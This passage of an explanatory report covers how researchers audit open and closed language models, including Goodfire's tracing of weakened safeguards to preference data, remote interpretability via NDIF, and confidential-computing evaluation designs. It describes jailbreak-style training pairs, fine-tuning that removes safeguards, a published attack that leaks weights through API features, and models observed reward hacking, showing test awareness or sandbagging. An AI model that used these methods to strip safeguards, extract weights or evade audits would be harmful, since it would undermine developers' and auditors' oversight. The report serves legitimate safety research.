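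Many people use altered versions of open-weight models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showing that its users had published more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. An audit of the original model therefore doesn't establish that its variants are safe.

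### What full openness adds

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data, checkpoints, training recipes and tests for its Olmo models as well as the weights. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used these materials to find out why training had weakened a safeguard.

Part of Olmo 3's training uses a dataset named Dolci, which has about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the ideal result as:

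P_after(y | x) ∝ P_before(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is its reward, and β limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. The pairs imply the reward, so nobody writes it down, and it includes anything the preferred responses have in common, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

Goodfire looks for these accidental rewards before training starts. It runs both responses in each pair through a model and uses a sparse autoencoder to see which features are active. It then uses statistical tests to find features that are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the predictions closely matched what the models later learned, with an R² of 0.9 (a perfect match would be 1).

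Training on Dolci improved general performance, but it also made models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this to preference pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the user tells the model it is a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer. Goodfire also found a group of pairs that rewarded stories about people whose flatulence kills fish, a behaviour few people would think to test for.

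Once researchers know which behaviour a dataset rewards by accident, they can remove the pairs responsible or change the reward:

r′ = r − λs

The score s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With corrections like these, Goodfire kept the improvement in performance without the loss of safety. It had less success with two other faults, as models still invented some web links and flattered users who wrote nonsense about physics.

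To check the method, Bhalla and colleagues planted a fault by rewriting the responses to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers. Goodfire's method found the cause, and its corrections made these mentions much rarer.

For most of these case studies, Goodfire trained Meta's Llama models on Ai2's data. It needed weights it could train and data it could read, but they didn't have to come from the same developer. The checkpoints matter more for questions about Olmo's own history. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 from before and after preference training, and found that a harmful behaviour had appeared in between. It used a probe to rank the preference pairs, removed the worst 30,000 or swapped their labels, and trained the model again. This reduced harmful responses more than ranking the pairs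 with gradients or a language-model judge.

Other researchers have used Olmo 3 to estimate how much individual training documents contribute to particular abilities. Ai2 explains that these estimates are meaningful only if researchers can confirm that the model was trained on those documents.

Publishing the data doesn't make every behaviour traceable. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a small sample of its assistant-training data. Many behaviours appeared even when the sample contained only coding or only reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess is that this training shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that includes these behaviours. Refusal was the main exception, so Goodfire's clearest success, which also concerned refusals, may not be typical.

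Kimi K3 is 400 times the size of that Olmo model, so researchers usually have to choose between a small model with a full record of its training and a very large one with almost none.

### The largest open-weight models

At the end of 2026, several developers offer weights for models with about a trillion parameters or more. The sizes and licences given below come from Digital Matters for the Kimi, Qwen and Mistral models, TrustList's *Ergo* for Amazon's model, and Tunguz for Inkling.

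| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 License |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Qwen3.8-Max License |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 975 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | About 120 billion | Apache 2.0 |

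Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4 models are also among the leading releases. OpenAI's model is from August 2025 and much smaller than the others, but it fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December at 4, 8 and 16 bits per weight, in files of 626 gigabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 2.22 terabytes. Interpretability researchers can study the 16-bit version or measure how compression changes the activations, which isn't possible with Kimi K3.

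### How far behind the best closed models?

People usually give the distance in months. yaroslavvb (2026) explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* how one such measure works:

gap = release date of the open model − date a closed model first matched its score

In June 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When progress is fast, a gap of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

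The research group Epoch AI, which collects its own measurements in *Open-weight models*, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its combined index of abilities, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

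AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was wider on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

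Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with open and closed rivals, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The differences between tests are striking:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
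| Terminal-Bench Science, public science tasks | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Amazon has a stake in how well Ergo scores, and results can depend on who runs the test. On another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Amazon measured 30.1% for Mistral Large 4, while Mistral cites 41%. But a difference that large wouldn't close the gap on long tasks, where the best closed model scores more than three times as high as any open one.

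With gaps of this size, the leading open-weight models still count as frontier models by Brundage and colleagues' definition. They are good subjects for studying how a model answers questions or writes short programs, but weaker stand-ins for a closed model that works alone for many hours. Some of the behaviour that worries auditors may appear only during such long tasks.

Auditors also can't count on new open-weight releases, because developers publish weights for commercial reasons and governments may intervene. Demand for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overwhelmed the company's computers within three days of the model's announcement, and Krywko (2026) suggests in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model further than those computers allowed. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities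 had met leading technology firms to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

### Do findings carry over to closed models?

Some findings about open-weight models probably carry over to closed ones, because both use similar designs, learn from much of the same public text and go through similar stages of training. Sparse autoencoders have worked on both kinds, and some attacks developed on an open-weight model have succeeded against closed ones.

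This shows that methods can carry over, although researchers have to train new probes and dictionaries for each model. The conclusions may still differ from model to model, even among open ones.

Access to the internals improved Goyal and colleagues' lie detection on all four of their models, but much more on Mistral's model than on Gemma. Heidari and colleagues tested a probe for test awareness on six models, and it matched what the model wrote better than a random direction did in only two of them. An auditor who had studied only one of these models could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

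Other findings have held up better. Goodfire found reward hacking in all three large open models it tested. In its work on preference data, training weakened safeguards in both Llama and Olmo, and in Llama models from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets all came from Ai2, though, so the similar results may be due more to Ai2's data than to preference training in general.

*The Model Organism Lottery* describes an experiment in which researchers used different training methods to plant a behaviour involving military submarines in several models. When they repeated the experiment with training data generated by another procedure, the logit lens and steering consistently revealed the behaviour less clearly, and the ranking of the training methods changed. If such training details affect what interpretability tools can find, outsiders have little basis for predicting what the tools would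 find in a closed model, because developers don't publish those details.

Studying open-weight models could also miss faults that exist only in the largest closed models, just as studying smaller models would have missed the test awareness found in Kimi K2.5.

A fault found in several open-weight families is a good reason to look for the same fault in a closed model, but it is much weaker evidence that the closed model has it. Failing to find a fault in open models is very little evidence that a closed model is free of it. Only someone with access to the closed model's activations can determine whether it has the fault.

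### The dispute over release

The access that helps auditors also lets anyone else remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo safety training, and attackers could get the model to write those examples. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has also defeated some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

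After releasing a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, see who is using them or force anyone to install a fix. Altering the largest models takes skill and a lot of computing power, which limits how many people can do it. But once one team publishes a version without safeguards, anyone can download it.

Refusal rates are poor evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures describe the models as released, but an attacker with the weights can modify a model so that it refuses less.

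Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. AISI warns that the narrowing gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

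Supporters of release reply that defenders need these models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. The Firefox experiment and the Hugging Face case show what skilled people can do with an open model, but neither measures whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

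Supporters also argue that critics should count only the risk a release adds to existing risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of this kind that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other open-weight models already did about as well, so on this measure the release added little risk. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Tse and colleagues add that many small increases in risk can build up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

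Closed models are not secure either. Customers have used fine-tuning services to override safeguards, and people misuse ordinary chat interfaces. With a closed model, though, a developer who notices this can suspend the account or fix the service.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to be the most durable protection for an open-weight model, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that the model never had. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, filtered models resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose safeguards were added after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But an attacker can still supply the missing information in the prompt or through a search tool. Private companies may also not make the effort to filter, because they have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for these models, according to *Open Technical Problems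 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, concluding that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. This does not settle whether to release the most capable models, which are the ones auditors most want to study.

Some developers now delay releasing the weights instead of withholding them. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then opened it to more users through an interface, and published the weights after completing its safety tests. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a similar plan, in which developers, cybersecurity experts and government authorities test the model for about three weeks before the release on 27 October.

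A delay gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still act on them, and once the weights are out, researchers who weren't on the list get the same access as those who were. However, Mistral kept training Large 4 during those three weeks, so tests of the early preview did not cover the model that people can now download. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change of this kind.

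## How can researchers study a large open model without their own GPUs?

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at 16 bits takes sixteen H100 GPUs, which rent for about $44 an hour in total. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with US government funding, hosts large open-weight models on its own GPUs and runs researchers' experiments on them for free. Researchers need only a laptop and NNsight, the library from the Eiffel Tower example.

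In the 2024 memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF's director, David Bau, explains that the service is needed because hardware and engineering problems put models above about 100 billion parameters out of reach for most academics, even when the weights are public.

### From the laptop to the model and back

NNsight first downloads a description of the model's structure, without the weights, so the researcher's laptop needs no GPU. The researcher then writes a block of Python to read, change or save chosen internal values, and marks it to run remotely.

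The code in this block does not run straight away. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, NNsight turns it into an intervention graph, a map of the researcher's operations and the points where they connect to the model. The model is also a graph, with a set of values V and a set of operations A that compute them. The researcher's additions form a second graph, with values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of connection join the graphs:

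getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes one of the model's values to one of the researcher's operations. A setter passes a result back, and the model continues with that result in place of its own value. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher needs a second run to change layer 5 using the output of layer 10, which depends on layer 5.

The laptop can test the graph on placeholders with the right dimensions but no actual values, which catches many mistakes before the request joins a queue. NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF as text.

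A model like Llama 3.1 405B is split across several GPUs, and each GPU receives the whole graph. When the computation reaches a getter, the server assembles the complete value from the GPUs' slices, applies the researcher's operations, and splits the result again so that the model can continue. At the end, the laptop downloads only the values the researcher chose to save.

More recent versions of NNsight change the middle of this process by extracting the researcher's Python code and running it alongside the model. When the code needs a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed the actual numbers. Researchers can therefore use ordinary Python conditions, such as changing the last layer only if the first layer's values stay below a threshold. But the code has to access layers in the order the model runs them, or it will wait for output from a layer that has already run.

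### A small experiment

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example of activation patching with Llama 3.1 8B. It uses two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The model normally predicts "Paris" for the second prompt.

The researcher asks for the output of the sixth layer and finds the last token of each landmark's name. At that token, the layer puts out a list of 4,096 numbers. The experiment copies the Colosseum's list over the Louvre's and lets the model finish:

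layer 6 output at "Louvre" ← layer 6 output at "Colosseum"

The model now completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome", so the copied numbers carried the information about the city.

A researcher also needs an unaltered run for comparison. NNsight can combine several runs in a session, which NDIF treats as a single request. The first run reads the Colosseum's activations, the second processes the Louvre prompt unchanged, and the third repeats it with the replacement. The activations stay on the server between runs, and because the session is one request, the researcher waits in the queue once instead of three times.

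The size of the download depends heavily on what the researcher saves. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the logits for two ten-token prompts take up roughly 5 megabytes at 16 bits each. If the code picks the highest-scoring next token on the server, it only needs to return one number per prompt.

### Why sharing a model cuts the cost

An experiment like this uses the GPUs for a second or two, but people who rent GPUs pay for the whole session. Suppose a researcher works on Llama 3.1 405B for eight hours, and the model is running for five minutes of that time. Renting sixteen H100s for the eight hours costs about $351, of which $3.65 covers the five minutes of computing. In principle, 96 researchers who work this way could share the same GPUs and split the bill.

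University computing centres can't easily let researchers share one loaded copy of a model because they usually assign whole machines to each user, who then has to load a separate copy. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, researchers using Anthropic's internal tool Garçon also need separate copies, because it lets them run any code on a model, which makes sharing unsafe. NDIF applies a researcher's changes only during that researcher's run and leaves the shared weights unchanged.

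In practice, people's requests will sometimes arrive together. The version of NDIF in the ICLR paper ran them one after another. If N people each submit a job of t seconds at the same moment, the average time until a job finishes is:

average time = t × (N + 1) / 2

With a hundred two-second jobs, the wait is 101 seconds, which is reasonable for someone who would otherwise have no access. But a single hour-long job would delay everyone behind it by an hour.

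Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the queue by simulating between 1 and 100 users of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, as the formula predicts, and response times became more variable. The requests were tiny, each retrieving one layer's output for a prompt of at most 24 tokens. The developers planned to batch several users' prompts together so that a single run of the model could process them all.

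### Is it faster?

The team also compared NDIF with running the same experiment directly on a server. Both used the same kind of machine, with four H100s. The task was activation patching on 32 sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people a pronoun-free sentence refers to next. The table gives average times in seconds for some of the models they tested, including several sizes of Meta's older OPT model:

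| Model | Loading, own server | Patching, own server | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that NDIF saves time for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but this is true only if loading time counts. The patching itself took longer on NDIF at every size, mostly because of communication between the laptop and the server. Someone who loads a model once and keeps using it would make up the loading time after about 27 batches for OPT 66B and about 114 for Llama 3.1 70B.

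The measurements also exclude time spent waiting behind other users, and they only cover models with up to 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which most researchers need the service. The better argument for NDIF is that its users don't have to pay for GPUs.

A second comparison shows that running the researcher's code next to the model saves time. Petals is a network in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. It generated ordinary text about as fast as NDIF, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changes the activations on the server. Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer and wait to receive the changed versions before it can run the next layer. At the test network's speed of about 60 megabytes per second, sending one layer's activations from Llama 3.1 405B for a 1,000-token text would take about half a second in each direction.

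### Models, users and funding

In mid-2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Hot models are presumably ready for immediate use, while warm ones have to load first. NDIF also names smaller models in *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an image generator. NDIF can load others on request, including checkpoints from partway through a model's training.

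NDIF can't keep all the largest models loaded, or "hot", at once because its servers don't have enough GPU memory. It has one server with eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total, and six servers with four A40s each, an older GPU with 48 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 takes up about 670 at 8 bits, so the H200 server can't hold both.

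Kimi K3 wouldn't fit, but Kimi K2.5 and the 4-bit version of Ergo would. NDIF could therefore offer a trillion-parameter model with its present hardware, but the largest models it advertised in mid-2026 dated from July 2024 and January 2025. Their age matters a great deal for a study of how the latest models behave as agents, though it may not matter for a study of how language models store facts.

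The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, which uses GPUs in Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's website. The project works with a group of 63 universities and colleges to train new users. People who don't write code can run some experiments in Workbench, a web browser application.

NDIF's pages differ on who may use the service. *Get Started* describes all models as open for public use, and anyone can register for a free key. But *The Fabric* limits the government-funded computers to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, a guide to another interpretability library called lmprobe, says access is restricted to people in the United States. A researcher elsewhere should probably find a US collaborator before planning a project around NDIF. The NNsight library has no such restriction, and the software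 that runs the service is also free, so a university with suitable GPUs can set up its own version.

### Moving and storing the results

Researchers who use NDIF don't have to pay to run the model, but they still have to decide what to do with its activations. Training a probe on 2,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each requires about 66 gigabytes of activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, which take 18 minutes to download at 60 megabytes per second. At that speed, downloading one layer's activations for a billion tokens, about 33 terabytes, would take more than six days.

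Researchers can avoid downloading the activations by doing more of the work on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B this way. A simple probe for one property needs only one weight for each value in an activation vector, so the trained probe is about 33 kilobytes, two million times smaller than the activations it learned from. Their library can also fine-tune a model remotely by training a small set of added weights, without changing the shared model's weights.

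NDIF doesn't work for training large sparse autoencoders. One with a million features takes more memory than Llama 3.1 405B leaves free on the H200 server. Collecting activations for a billion tokens would also keep other users off all eight GPUs for about three days, even at 40% of the GPUs' peak speed. NDIF is best suited to experiments with many short runs, such as patching, steering, and training probes on modest amounts of text.

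### Running other people's code

The operators of a shared service also have to protect it from its users. The intervention graph helps because it can contain only operations that the server recognises. The newer versions of NNsight provide less of this protection because they run the researcher's Python code, which can read files, open network connections or run forever unless something prevents it.

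The table of contents of NNsight's technical guide lists a whitelist of Python modules for remote experiments. The whitelist restricts what code can import, but Python is hard to lock down completely because ordinary objects often provide indirect routes to the rest of the system. A shared server also needs limits on time and memory, or one user's endless loop would block the queue. Stricter rules make the service safer but rule out some legitimate experiments, such as those that need an unusual library.

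The weights need little protection, since anyone can download them elsewhere. The main risks are to the cluster and other researchers' unpublished work.

### eDIF, Neuronpedia and commercial platforms

A European counterpart, eDIF, uses the same NNsight interface. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Guggenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and a pilot with 16 researchers from across Europe. The participants studied models ranging from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The platform was stable overall, but users reported long downloads of activations and occasional interruptions to their experiments. This feasibility study had few users, so it doesn't show how well eDIF would handle the demand a continent-wide service might attract.

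Neuronpedia, a free public website, stores results that others have already computed, so researchers can avoid most of the computation. Visitors can look up a feature from a published dictionary, such as one of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections, and see its label and the texts that activate it most strongly. For some models, they can also strengthen a feature and watch the output change, or trace a circuit for a prompt. This is the quickest way to find out whether a dictionary contains, for example, a feature for deception, and visitors don't have to train a dictionary or label its features themselves.

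Neuronpedia's users depend on what others have chosen to compute. They can't patch an arbitrary attention head, and if a dictionary has split a concept badly or missed it, looking up more features won't help. They would need to work with the model's activations directly, through NDIF or on their own GPUs.

Goodfire sells access to interpretability tools. In December 2024 it launched Ember, an interface that let customers find and adjust sparse autoencoder features in two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Customers didn't have to do the engineering themselves, but they got access to Goodfire's features rather than unrestricted access to every internal value. Goodfire later published the sparse autoencoders for both models, so researchers can also use them without Ember.

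If none of these services offers the model, researchers' usual commercial option is to rent GPUs and install the software themselves. Renting GPUs for Kimi K3 costs about $87 an hour, so researchers can save money by developing the experiment on a small model first. NNsight code often needs only a new model name and a few changed layer names to run on a larger model.

### Dependence on grants and open weights

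Researchers who use NDIF depend on continued funding from the National Science Foundation. Even at October's H100 price, renting eight GPUs for a year would cost $192,000, not including pay for the engineers who keep the service running. If the funding stopped, researchers' NNsight code would still work, but most would have nowhere to run it on a 405-billion-parameter model.

The service also depends on developers to release weights. NDIF cannot host Claude, GPT or Gemini, so its users can study the internals of those models only if the developers run a similar service or let someone else run one.

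## Could a developer open a closed model's internals without losing its weights?

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still give researchers more than text. Its interface could return token probabilities, activations or gradients, and could let researchers alter the model. Each addition permits more research but also reveals something about the model.

### What each kind of access permits and leaks

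| What the interface offers | Research it permits | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Tests of behaviour | Examples for training an imitation |
| Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Measuring how close the model came to another answer | Better examples for an imitation |
| Full logits | Comparing the scores of every possible next token | The model's width and most of its final layer |
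| Activations from chosen layers | Probes and sparse autoencoders | The width, plus examples of what the layers compute |
| Changes to activations | Patching and steering | Ways around the safeguards |
| Gradients | Fast estimates of patching, stronger attacks on safeguards | Those same attacks, and in some cases weights |
| Fine-tuning | Recovering abilities that a model hides | A version of the model without safeguards |

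Even a model's text replies are valuable to a competitor, who can train another model to imitate them. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through large-scale automated queries (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

The risk from gradients depends on where in the model the interface takes them. Let g be the list of numbers that enters the final scoring step, and z_i the logit for token i. The gradient of that logit is the row of weights that produces it:

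∂z_i / ∂g = W_i

An interface that returned this gradient for every token would reveal all the final layer's weights. Gradients at the input mix the effects of all the layers, so nobody can read individual weights from them this way.

Fine-tuning reveals little about the weights if the developer keeps the altered copy. The danger is misuse rather than loss of the weights, which may be why developers have sold fine-tuning to customers but withheld activations.

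In mid-2026, anyone could send prompts to a commercial model, but developers still heavily restricted access to its chain of thought and internals, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Researchers who need token probabilities should check the current documentation before designing a study, because developers sometimes withdraw such options. In 2023, for example, OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt, which researchers could have used to measure the probability a model assigned to a given text.

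### What Carlini's team recovered

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that commercial interfaces were leaking some of the models' weights. The leak follows from the way a transformer computes its logits:

z = W · g(p)

Here h is the model's width, and g(p) is the list of h numbers that the model computes for a prompt p. The matrix W has h columns and a row for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, turns 16,384 numbers into about 128,000 logits. Each list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns, so the lists vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts someone tries. Anyone with enough complete lists can count these directions to learn the width.

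The same lists reveal W up to an unknown h × h matrix G:

recovered layer = W · G

The attacker has the right layer, but in unfamiliar coordinates. Queries can never determine W exactly, because rotating the internal coordinates throughout a transformer doesn't change its outputs.

No commercial interface known to the team returned full logits. Some did return the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and together these features gave away the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the team tried its method on five models:

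| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team left the final layers of the last three models alone for security reasons, then deleted the data it had collected.

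OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence that Carlini and colleagues discuss is to refuse requests that combine probabilities with score adjustments, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A developer can also add fake dimensions to the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

The final layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 2.1 billion in Llama 3.1 405B, or half a percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. Their result matters more as a warning that features that look harmless can leak weights when combined.

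### Could activations reveal the whole model?

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the final layer, because the computation before it is not linear. Earlier researchers had copied entire networks almost exactly, in one case using gradients, but those networks were small and simple. Their methods do not work on large language models, which are far bigger and contain attention blocks. Language models also take tokens as input, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts.

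Access to activations would remove some of these obstacles. An attacker who saw each layer's inputs and outputs could work on one layer at a time. If the interface exposed the values on both sides of a single matrix, they might find that matrix with ordinary algebra. The output of a whole layer is safer to share because a layer combines attention with a non-linear feed-forward block.

A model's size protects its weights less than it seems to. The activations that Llama 3.1 405B's layers output for 200,000 tokens, roughly two novels, contain more numbers than the model has weights. That doesn't mean anyone can solve for the weights, and a model trained to imitate the activations would only be an approximate copy. No one has shown whether an attacker could rebuild a frontier model from its activations. A developer can avoid depending on the answer by letting researchers use activations but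 limiting how many they can take away.

### Sending the experiment to the model

NDIF already runs researchers' code next to open-weight models and returns only what they choose to save. A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model, but the developer would decide what the service could return.

Most audits need to export very little data. A probe produces one score per token, so its scores for a million tokens come to about 2 megabytes, compared with 33 gigabytes for the activations of one Llama layer. If the developer let out one gigabyte per day, an auditor could export one layer's activations for about 30,000 tokens each day. At that rate, smuggling out the weights at 16 bits would take more than two years, although a less precise 4-bit copy would take only about seven months.

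A limit on volume cannot protect small secrets. A layer outputs as many numbers per token as the model is wide, so a single token's activations would reveal the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold. A dishonest researcher could also write code that hides pieces of the weights inside results that look like ordinary measurements. The developer would therefore have to check the code or allow only operations from an approved list.

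The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret. If the experiment runs on ordinary servers, the developer can read them and might train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation without this secrecy.

Auditors could instead work in a secure room, on machines they cannot copy anything from. Apollo Research suggests this way of giving evaluators access even to the weights, and compares the problem to ones the cybersecurity industry has already solved. Brundage and colleagues describe two related measures. A clean room is an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information, and a clean team is a group of people who may see it but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. A room on the developer's premises protects the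 weights well, but it does not hide the test from the developer.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to protect both the model and the test by running them inside an enclave, a part of a computer that its own operator cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the hardware does this.

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in ordinary memory. Someone who inspected that memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

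Both parties also need to know which program is running. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next layer's code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key that the manufacturer has certified, producing a signed report called an attestation.

Each party first sends a random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Before sending anything else, it checks the report's signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Outsiders can tell what a hash stands for only if they can build the same program from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise they know only that the software hasn't changed, not what it does.

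An enclave can still run a program that leaks data, but developers don't want auditors to read the code that runs their models, and auditors may want to hide their scoring code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as adding or multiplying lists of numbers, and none that could send data elsewhere.

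The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak or if the manufacturer conspires with the company that runs the computers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is also limited against sophisticated physical attacks, so the machines may need enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Methods that rely on encryption alone would not require trusting the chip, but *OTRO* (2026) describes them as too slow for interactive use.

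### The glass-box proposal

An enclave hides a model completely, so an interpretability researcher needs a controlled way to examine its internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, combines three parts into what it calls a de facto glass-box architecture.

Shielded hardware holds the model and the auditor's test. A standard instrumentation interface gives the auditor analytical signals without revealing the weights. Every result has to leave through a controlled channel, which limits how much an auditor could extract.

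The interface makes this more than a private version of an ordinary test. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it lets an auditor record activations, steer the model, see which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, and compute gradients at the input. That covers probes, patching and the gradient methods that did best in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. It would not let an auditor fine-tune the model, the method that exposed the sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' game. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has described a similar design, on which Alejandro Tlaie Boria has worked.

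A common interface would also save work. Without one, every evaluator has to adapt its tools to each developer's private software, and each developer has to review every evaluator's tools from scratch.

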